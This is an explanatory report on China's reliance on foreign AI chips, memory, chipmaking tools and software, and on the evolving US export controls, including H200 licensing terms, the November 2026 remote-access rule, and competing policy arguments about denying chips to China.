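# China's dependence on foreign AI chips and software, and the export controls on them

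## What China buys from abroad and why it is hard to replace

Chinese AI companies depend on foreign suppliers for much of the hardware and software they use to build and run their models. The American company Nvidia designs the processors they prefer, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them. South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory used with those processors, and ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced of these goods to China, and some allied governments have added their own restrictions. China's government has responded with subsidies and has pressed Chinese firms to buy Chinese chips. The main beneficiary is Huawei, a telecommunications company that has become the country's leading designer of AI processors.

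An AI chip is a processor built to train and run AI models. Training means building a model from data. Thousands of chips work for weeks or months on a single calculation, constantly exchanging results as they adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up the model. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. A chip can be decent at inference but poor at training, which greatly affects what China can replace.

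### The production chain of an AI chip

No country makes an advanced AI chip by itself. The table lists the steps in making one, the leading foreign suppliers for each step, and the Chinese firms that would have to replace them.

| Step | Leading foreign suppliers | Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia (US) | Huawei, Cambricon |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (Germany) | Empyrean |
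| Chipmaking machines | ASML (Netherlands), Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | SMEE, Naura |
| Printing the logic die | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT, XMC |
| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |
| Servers | Nvidia, with assemblers such as Foxconn (Taiwan) | Huawei |
| Software to run models | CUDA (Nvidia) | CANN (Huawei) |

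Engineers at companies like Nvidia and Huawei design chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software. They describe what the circuit should do, and the software turns the description into a layout of billions of transistors and checks it for faults. A mistake found after manufacture can delay a chip by months, so nobody designs an advanced chip without these tools. Empyrean, the best-known Chinese vendor, offers a narrower range of them than its American rivals.

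A factory then prints the layout onto silicon. The piece that does the arithmetic is called the logic die. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node and has a name such as 7 nm or 3 nm. A smaller number means more transistors per unit of area, but the names no longer measure any part of the circuit, so transistor density is a better basis for comparison. In a 2026 comparison of Huawei with Nvidia, the research institute Epoch AI gives roughly 224 million transistors per square millimetre for the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's new Rubin chip, and 113 million for the best process that SMIC has in mass production. A Chinese designer therefore gets about half as many transistors from the same area of silicon.

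Much of this gap comes from lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto the silicon. The wavelength of their light limits how fine the pattern can be. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use wavelengths down to 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres, and only they can print the finest patterns in a single exposure. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. SMIC instead uses multipatterning, building up one fine layer from several coarser DUV exposures that must line up almost perfectly. This works, but each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error.

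Manufacturing defects ruin a larger share of large dies than of small ones. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any (the yield) is e^(−D×A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die in square millimetres. In an example from Epoch AI, a process on which 70% of 137 mm² phone chips work would produce only 12% working dies at 800 mm², close to the largest size a lithography machine can print. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, many of them reportedly from TSMC. The Ascend 950 of 2026 relies much more on SMIC, and Huawei shrank the dies to about 400 mm². At the defect rate in the phone-chip example, the smaller size alone would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. Actual yields are often better than the formula implies, because designers can switch off a faulty section and still sell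 the chip. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reported yields at the 7 nm node of under 50% for SMIC and 90% for TSMC.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of ordinary memory dies that sits beside the logic die and connects to it through thousands of very short wires. China's CXMT and the smaller XMC are only beginning to make HBM in quantity, and Epoch AI considers its supply the tightest limit on Huawei's production in 2026.

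Fast memory matters most in the second of inference's two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the user's whole request at once and does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. In the second, called decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it has to read the model's weights from memory again for every token. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the memory and the logic die, therefore limits the speed of decode. If a model's weights fill 80 gigabytes, a chip with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second can read them 50 times a second, so a single user gets at most 50 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. At 1.6 terabytes a second, the limit is 20. Operators can partly compensate by serving many users each time the chip reads the weights, but a chip with less bandwidth is still slower.

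Those two bandwidths belong to the two versions of the Ascend 950, which share the same logic dies. The 950DT has the faster memory. For the 950PR's slower memory, Epoch AI infers that Huawei used something close to LPDDR, a cheaper memory common in phones, because CXMT could supply it in volume at the start of 2026 but could not supply enough HBM. Huawei markets the 950PR for prefill, the job least affected by slow memory. The older 910C, with its Korean memory, had twice the 950PR's bandwidth.

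Packaging joins the logic dies and memory stacks on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with fine copper wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two logic dies and eight HBM stacks this way. One failed joint can waste a package full of good parts, so yield matters here too. China starts from a strong position in packaging because JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have decades of experience in outsourced packaging work, and it can still import many of the tools for the newer bonding methods.

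The finished chips go into servers, and the servers go into racks. Training depends heavily on the links between chips, because a chip sits idle while it waits for results from the others. Nvidia's NVL72 rack joins 72 chips, each able to send 900 gigabytes a second to the others. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips across 16 racks, at about 400 gigabytes a second each. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them, which takes more power and cabling and leads to more breakdowns. Epoch AI thinks this is arguably where Huawei competes best with Nvidia.

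The last foreign dependency is the software that turns a programmer's model into instructions for the chip. A Chinese laboratory that switches from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's must also switch from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN, which is more than a decade younger and far less mature.

### How to compare one chip with another

US export rules measure a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. The rules ignore sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and lets vendors advertise doubled speeds.

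The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. It does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

- H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or a TPP of about 15,800
- Ascend 950: about 1,000 × 8 = 8,000

Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale. The Ascend 950 does about 2,000 trillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers, and 2,000 × 4 is again 8,000.

Analysts add up fleets of different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total computing speed. The Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100, so 100,000 of them make roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates the figure from 8-bit speeds, or from 16-bit speeds where a chip does not support the 8-bit format.

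By TPP, the legal measure, Huawei's 2026 chip, the 950, is weaker than its 2025 chip, the 910C. The 910C does about 752 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to Blablová and Rahman, so its TPP is about 12,000, three quarters of an H100's. The 950's much smaller dies help explain its lower TPP. The 950 is still faster on work in 8-bit floating-point numbers, a format the 910C lacks.

More importantly, both measures leave out memory. The Ascend 950DT has half the arithmetic throughput of an H100 but comparable memory bandwidth, so counting it as half an H100 understates its performance in the decode stage. Price also affects the comparison. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's much stronger B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic throughput per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

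H100-equivalents also leave out networks and software, which overstates Huawei's performance. Even Nvidia's H100s reached only 70–75% of their theoretical peak on 16-bit matrix multiplication, the basic operation of AI models, in trials cited by Blablová and Rahman. H100-equivalents are adequate for showing that one fleet is ten times another, but unreliable for measuring a gap of 20%.

### Three meanings of dependence

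"China depends on foreign chips" can refer to what Chinese firms buy, where their computing power comes from, or what is inside the chips they call Chinese. The numbers for these differ enough that arguments over the controls often go wrong by mixing them up.

Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the share at 50%. For 2024, Blablová and Rahman report estimates that roughly one million Nvidia chips were legally delivered to China, about five times the 200,000 Ascend 910B chips that Huawei reportedly made.

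Nvidia's five-to-one lead over Huawei that year changes when it is measured in computing power instead of chips. Many of the Nvidia chips were H20s, a model that Nvidia had slowed to comply with the US limits. An H20 does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 15% of an H100's rate. A 910B does 376 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 38% of an H100's rate. If all one million Nvidia chips had been H20s, they would have supplied about 150,000 H100-equivalents against Huawei's 76,000, a lead of two to one. The real ratio was higher because some were H800s, which kept the H100's arithmetic speed. But the H20 has 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, compared with 1.6 for the 910B. Measured by bandwidth, Nvidia's lead would have been more than twelve to one even if all its chips had been H20s.

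Outside China, where Nvidia sells its best chips, counting chips overstates Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, but with less than 4% of the total computing power.

How hard foreign chips are to replace also depends on what they are used for. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, planned to use Huawei's chips for inference (running trained models) and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Such a firm could do most of its daily work on Chinese chips and still need foreign ones to train its next model.

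People most often forget to measure China's dependence by the share of foreign components in its chips. A teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another Chinese firm, Sophgo, despite the controls, and used memory that Chinese companies had stockpiled before a US ban took effect. Yet every one of those 910Cs counts as Chinese if dependence is measured by chip purchases. Epoch estimates that about a third of Huawei's AI chips still contain foreign HBM in 2026, though that figure rests partly on guesses about smuggling. Even chips with no foreign components are made in factories that use many foreign machines.

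### What the import figures count

China's trade statistics don't show any of these shares, although people often try to derive them from the import totals. According to the National Bureau of Statistics' annual communiqué, *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报*, China imported 591.7 billion integrated circuits in 2025, worth 3.04 trillion yuan (about $420 billion). Its crude oil imports cost 2.12 trillion yuan. The consultancy ANDAMAN PARTNERS puts chip imports at $182 billion for January to April 2026, against $101 billion for crude oil. In the first ten months of 2026, the latest period covered by customs data, the value of chip imports was 58% higher than a year earlier, according to *10月进口增速再超出口，中国市场在买啥？* (2026) on the *People's Daily* website, 人民网.

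The average chip China imported in 2025 cost about 5 yuan, or 70 US cents. The vast majority were for phones, cars, appliances and other goods that China assembles. A hundred thousand AI chips at $40,000 each, enough for a very large data centre, would add about 1% to the value of 2025 chip imports and almost nothing to the number. Many AI chips also enter the country mounted on boards or inside servers, which fall under a separate customs heading for data-processing equipment and parts. Imports under that heading rose 126.2% in the same ten months, which may reflect more AI hardware, but the heading also covers ordinary computers and memory modules.

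Many of the chips China imports leave the country again. China exported 349.5 billion chips in 2025, worth 1.44 trillion yuan. Some had come from abroad only for packaging or testing, and customs officials record a chip's full value each time it crosses the border (Tom's Hardware, *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion*). Gao Shiwang, spokesman for a Chinese trade body for machinery and electronics, regards the surge in chip imports as essentially a reflection of the export boom and not a full measure of domestic demand (张, 2026, *同比大涨35.2%！10月出口继续高位运行，集成电路、自动数据处理设备等产品出口金额翻倍*, *National Business Daily*).

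A worldwide memory shortage has raised chip prices so much that trade values are a poor guide to quantities. Chip exports rose 101.9% by value in the first ten months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's foreign trade growth picks up pace on stellar imports* (2026). In January and February their value rose 72.6%, but Tom's Hardware reports that the number of chips grew by only 13.7%. In October export value rose 137.1%, and one estimate in 张's article puts the rise in export prices at 143%, which would mean that China shipped slightly fewer chips than a year before. Imports may not have followed the same pattern. Xu Yingming, a researcher at the commerce ministry's academy, told 人民网 that the electronics imports behind the AI boom had grown in both price and volume. So some of the 58% is extra hardware, but the published totals do not separate out AI chips.

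The official figures also omit smuggled chips and those that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres, since the rented chips never enter China.

Machinery imports are a better indicator of dependence. Imports of 13 main types of semiconductor equipment rose 50.6% in the first nine months of 2026, according to 人民网. Some of that equipment presumably went to the plants that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China. The rest went to Chinese chipmakers, which still buy foreign tools to build factories whose chips are meant to replace foreign ones.

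## What the export controls forbid and how they are applied

American law requires sellers to apply for a licence to export AI chips to China, rather than banning the sales outright. For most of the time since 2022, the government has told sellers of the best chips to expect a refusal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issues the rules and decides on applications. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

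### When a sale needs a licence

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, each with a code. AI chips are in entry 3A090, and the servers and other computers that contain them are in 4A090. Within 3A090, paragraph a covers the most powerful chips, paragraph b a band of weaker ones, and paragraph c high-bandwidth memory. Whether a listed item needs a licence depends partly on its destination. China is in Country Group D:5, a group of more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, and BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China. Macau is not in the group but gets the same treatment under the chip rules.

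BIS publishes the standard it will use to review each kind of license application. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant gives a compelling reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each sale with no presumption either way. Switching between the two standards can open or close a market without any change to the list of controlled chips.

Other restrictions depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List names companies and institutions that US officials regard as a threat to national security or foreign policy, and sellers need a licence to send them even ordinary American goods. Huawei has been on the list since 2019 and SMIC since 2020.

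The controls also apply to goods made abroad. They would matter much less otherwise, because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to a foreign-made good if American technology or software went into it directly, or if the factory's essential equipment came from such technology. Every factory that makes advanced chips uses American machines, so in practice the rule reaches all of them. The United States used it to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added more rules of this type, mainly for chipmaking machines.

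Controls based only on where the chips were going proved too easy to get around, because a Chinese company could order chips through a subsidiary in a country with no restrictions. Since 17 November 2023, sellers of AI chips have therefore needed a licence for any destination if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

### The limits on chips sent to China

The first AI chip controls, of 7 October 2022, covered a chip if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training, just met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 (624 × 8) and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed but cut the links to 400 gigabytes a second. Both chips were legal under the 2022 rules, and the Chinese company DeepSeek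 trained its V3 model of December 2024 on H800s.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition on links and brought in performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its logic dies in square millimetres. The density test stops a designer from escaping the limit by cutting one powerful chip into several small ones. Combining paragraphs a and b, a data-centre chip now needs a licence if it meets any of these conditions:

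- TPP of at least 4,800
- TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6
- TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within these limits. Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, just under the middle limit of 2,400. Its logic die is about 814 mm², so its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold in the last line. The H20 therefore needed no licence. The rule did not cover memory bandwidth, which was higher on the H20 than on the H100.

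The Trump administration closed this gap without publishing a rule. BIS can impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company, and in April 2025 it told Nvidia that it would need one for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth. Three months later the administration promised to grant the licences. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from the licensed sales. Lawyers questioned that arrangement, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 Act forbids charging a fee for an export licence.

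In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a 25% share. The administration chose to collect this share as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, which avoids calling it an export tax.

### The terms for selling an H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, put that decision into the regulations. The H200 remains on the control list, since its total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832 is more than three times the 4,800 that triggers a licence requirement. The rule moved applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

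| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Under both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The TPP limit is barely above the TPP of the MI325X, which the rule lists as an example of a qualifying chip, so BIS probably chose the limit to fit it. The B200 is well over both limits and remains under a presumption of denial. The H200 is still a large step up from the H20, with 6.7 times its arithmetic speed and about twice that of Huawei's Ascend 950.

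Performance is only the first hurdle. The exporter also has to certify or document that:

- its exports of that chip to China and Macau will come to no more than half, measured in TPP, of what it has shipped to users in the United States since the chip's launch
- the sale will not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips, or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users
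- an independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will test a sample from each shipment, on American soil, before it leaves
- no military, intelligence or weapons user and no company on the Entity List will receive the chips or remote access to them
- the buyer has procedures for screening its own customers and for guarding the building

If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places. The buyer may not pass on the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not on that list unless BIS agrees.

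The cap limits a chip's shipments to China to half of its shipments to American users, which makes it hard for Nvidia to design another chip specially for China, as it did with the H20. Such a chip would have no American sales, and the policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. A B200 with one logic die instead of two would face both obstacles, even though its TPP of about 18,000 and bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second would be comfortably inside the limits on each. An application for the H20 itself would run into the same problem. The cap is generous for the H200. If Nvidia had shipped two million to American users, it could ask to send a million to China.

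The condition on factory capacity is much harder to interpret. TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips on closely related processes, so almost any wafer of H200s for China could have been a wafer of Blackwells for an American buyer. A strict official could refuse every application while American customers are waiting for chips, but a lenient one could approve them on the grounds that Nvidia had planned its production in advance. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, and it can lawfully approve or reject nearly all of them.

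The policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Officials weigh a Chinese company's application for H200s on its merits if the chips are for a data centre in Shanghai, but the application faces a presumption of denial if they are for one in Singapore. Applications to ship H200s to China from a third country also face a presumption of denial.

### Chinese companies outside China

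In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to cover third countries with a single worldwide system of controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere. Eighteen close allies would have been largely exempt. Countries under an arms embargo would have got nothing, and most others would each have had a national allowance of 790 million TPP up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also put export controls on the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, those trained with 10^26 operations or more.

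Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, after protests from chip companies and foreign governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but did not produce one for 18 months.

When BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule, it accidentally put the headquarters requirement in doubt. The requirement dated from 2023, but the Diffusion Rule had moved it into the section of the regulations that set up the new worldwide licence, so exporters began to ask whether BIS had stopped enforcing it too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that a chip for a Chinese-owned company still needs a licence in any country outside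 the United States. The guidance added no new restriction, and it said that, "until further notice", genuine data-centre operators need not stop using chips they already had.

### The limit on rented computing

The headquarters requirement covered chips that a Chinese company bought, but did not clearly cover chips that it rented from another owner. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a January 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese firm needed a licence to buy B200s but could rent thousands of them from a Malaysian company.

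On 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, with a rule that took effect three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any overseas data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or the other embargoed countries. The rule uses the administration's new official term for AI chips, "super intelligence" chips. A seller needs the licence if it has "knowledge" of that use, which in US export law includes being aware that the use is highly probable. If a data centre takes on such customers after it has received its chips, its owner or operator needs the licence. BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban.

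A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 TPP. Dividing by the TPP of each chip gives the number that a data centre can devote to Chinese customers without a licence:

- H20: 12,000,000 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 5,068
- H100 or H200: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758
- B200: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333

The last figure is fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. On 758 chips, that would take about five months. A run of 10^26 operations, the size at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled the model's weights, would take more than ten years if the chips reached 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. Under the limit, a smaller laboratory could therefore train a model that was strong two years ago, or run a lot of inference, but could not train at the scale of the leading American companies.

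A firm might try to get around the limit by renting 700 H100s from each of ten operators. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Training one model across ten sites would need such a link, but inference would not, because each site can answer its own requests with its own copy of the model. Splitting orders should therefore avoid the limit more easily for inference than for training.

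The rule has other gaps. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose videos for a social media feed or products for an online shopper, on the ground that they pose less of a threat to national security. But large Chinese internet companies run such systems abroad, and the same chips can also train language models, so the exemption works as intended only if the data centre operator knows what its customer is running. And because the new control applies to supplying chips to overseas data centres, it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents from a data centre inside the United States.

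Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a business that needs new Nvidia chips every year or two.

The legality of the operators' past business is also in dispute. In the rule, BIS makes an assertion about the legal status of earlier deployments with remote Chinese users, which Morrison Foerster calls significant but contestable. If those deployments broke the old rules, the operators and their suppliers could face penalties even if they get a licence now. The operators can point to the opinions of 2009 and 2014, and Wiley states in its alert that before November 2026 the controls did not bar data centres from offering remote access. But BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing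 ones, and in its May guidance it applied the 2023 requirement to chips that are "for" a Chinese-owned company. An ordinary cloud provider with some Chinese customers looks safe under the old opinions, but a company that bought chips to fill one Chinese customer's order, in a building put up for that customer, has a much weaker case.

The same rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion to other users higher than normal in these five countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add more after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent, such as an American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia, are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. According to Stan (2026), in *US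 curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, these reports are monthly. The limit on Chinese customers still applies to exempt companies. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the US export control system.

In this rule, BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule but partly revived its approach. Licences are now required for exports to five named countries rather than to most of the world, and those five have no guaranteed allowance.

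### Chips that foreign factories make for other designers

A Chinese company can also design its own chip and have a foreign factory make it, as Huawei did through Sophgo at TSMC. The factory sees the chip's layout and the customer's name, but the customer can lie about what the chip is for and who will end up with it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made at roughly the 16 nm node or below is an AI chip controlled under paragraph a of 3A090. They can drop the presumption if the designer is on an approved list or has a recognised authorised status, or if a trusted factory or packager confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so the transistor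 count separates phone processors from large AI chips without relying on the customer's claims.

The November 2026 rule removed some of these ways out for designers that are not approved or authorised. The ones that remain depend on where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. The change is aimed at designers in places where AI chips require a licence, which now include Singapore and Malaysia. Those countries would be obvious places to set up a front company like the one Huawei used.

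### Why the rules keep changing

The law firm Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend since 2022 towards wider controls, "albeit in fits and starts". This describes the rules for data centres and factories outside China well, but the rules on sales to China itself are looser than in 2024. The best chip Nvidia could sell there that year was the H20, and since January 2026 it has been able to apply to sell one almost seven times as fast.

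BIS can change the rules easily because the 2018 Act lets it skip the public notice and comment that most US regulations must go through. It used that power for both the January and November rules. BIS is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. It can also act by private letter, as it did with the H20.

The people with this power disagree with each other. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made a point of stating in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, had ordered and written the November rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, told Stan that he had never seen this happen before. BIS probably disowned the drafting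 because it had lost an argument over the rule, though the press release doesn't indicate what the agency would have preferred.

Commerce was also under pressure from outside. Shortly before the rule appeared, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Nvidia was in a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had made deals for about $12 billion of its chips, some of which may have gone to China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that America's most advanced AI chips were not for sale to China. That is consistent with the H200 policy only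 because the H200 is no longer among the most advanced.

The trade war also affects how the controls are applied, because China has strong leverage through rare earths, a group of metals used in the powerful magnets inside electric motors, missiles and much factory machinery. China does about nine tenths of the world's refining of these metals. In April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. Car factories in several countries ran short within weeks. When the US government agreed in July to let the H20 back into China, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the deal over magnets.

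The clearest exchange of restrictions between the United States and China came that autumn. Until then, a company on the Entity List could often keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary. On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed firms. Nine days later China announced that goods made anywhere in the world would need a licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. This closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule, and China would review uses in advanced chipmaking case by case. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, but after he met President Xi Jinping on 30 October, both governments suspended their new rules for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026.

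The Affiliates Rule is suspended through 10 January 2027 under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the US-China trade truce. China has also extended the suspension of its ban on selling goods with military uses to 16 American organisations, for two months from 10 November, although Chinese exporters still have to apply for permission, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) reports a similar extension for 11 other organisations and attributes it to trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Neither Chinese announcement mentions the rare-earth rules,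 whose one-year suspension was also due to end on 10 November.

Bargaining explains the H20 reversal and the fate of the Affiliates Rule well, but not the limit on rented computing, which directly hurts Chinese AI companies and which the United States imposed six days after the extended truce began. Washington may have judged that Beijing would not give up the truce over data centres in Malaysia, or the Megaspeed scandal may have made waiting too politically damaging at home. Unless the two governments agree on another extension, the Affiliates Rule takes effect after 10 January 2027, five weeks before the deadline for data centres with Chinese customers.

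## Three views of what the controls should do

Almost everyone in Washington who argues about the controls wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, but they disagree about how chip sales affect that lead. Supporters of the denial view think every advanced chip that reaches China shrinks the lead. Supporters of the sales view think licensed exports of second-best chips help preserve it, because they keep China as a customer of American companies and take orders away from Huawei. Supporters of the backfire view, who are common in Beijing and include some in the West, expect the controls to leave China with a stronger chip industry of its own, even if they cause delays in the meantime.

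### The case for denial

Chris McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, gave one of the fullest versions of this argument in December 2025, just after President Trump announced the H200 sales. McGuire worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. His reasoning goes like this:

1. Computing power is the one part of AI in which the United States clearly leads. McGuire rates China as equal or better in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation.
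2. The leading models need more computing power every year. The amount that goes into the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018.
3. China cannot fill the gap itself. Without foreign machines SMIC is stuck at the 7 nm node, and Huawei cannot make enough chips to compensate for their lower speed.
4. The American lead will therefore grow if the United States refuses to sell, and selling would erode the only clear advantage it has.

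The second step explains why supporters of denial are unimpressed by Huawei's progress. China can fall further behind even if Huawei improves every year. Suppose a Chinese laboratory could match the largest training run today and then doubled its computing power every year. After two years it would have 4 times as much, but the largest run would need 4.2 × 4.2 = 17.6 times as much, so the laboratory could manage less than a quarter of it.

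Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, explains more fully than McGuire why a lead in AI matters, in a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people far more deeply. He thinks the most dangerous model might be one that a laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and the Ministry of State Security. He concludes, "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China."

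Amodei relies on the scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power to train them. He reasons that because China makes few chips, it cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. This is a good argument that China will struggle to overtake the United States, but a weaker one that it will fall far behind. Amodei concedes that distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones. Anthropic also competes with the laboratories that the controls hold back, though Amodei says that protecting American companies from competition has never been his goal.

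He was blunter at Davos in January, where he compared the H200 sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The comparison is poor because a single bomb changes a country's position overnight, while it takes tens of thousands of AI chips to make a difference, and China already has a lot of them.

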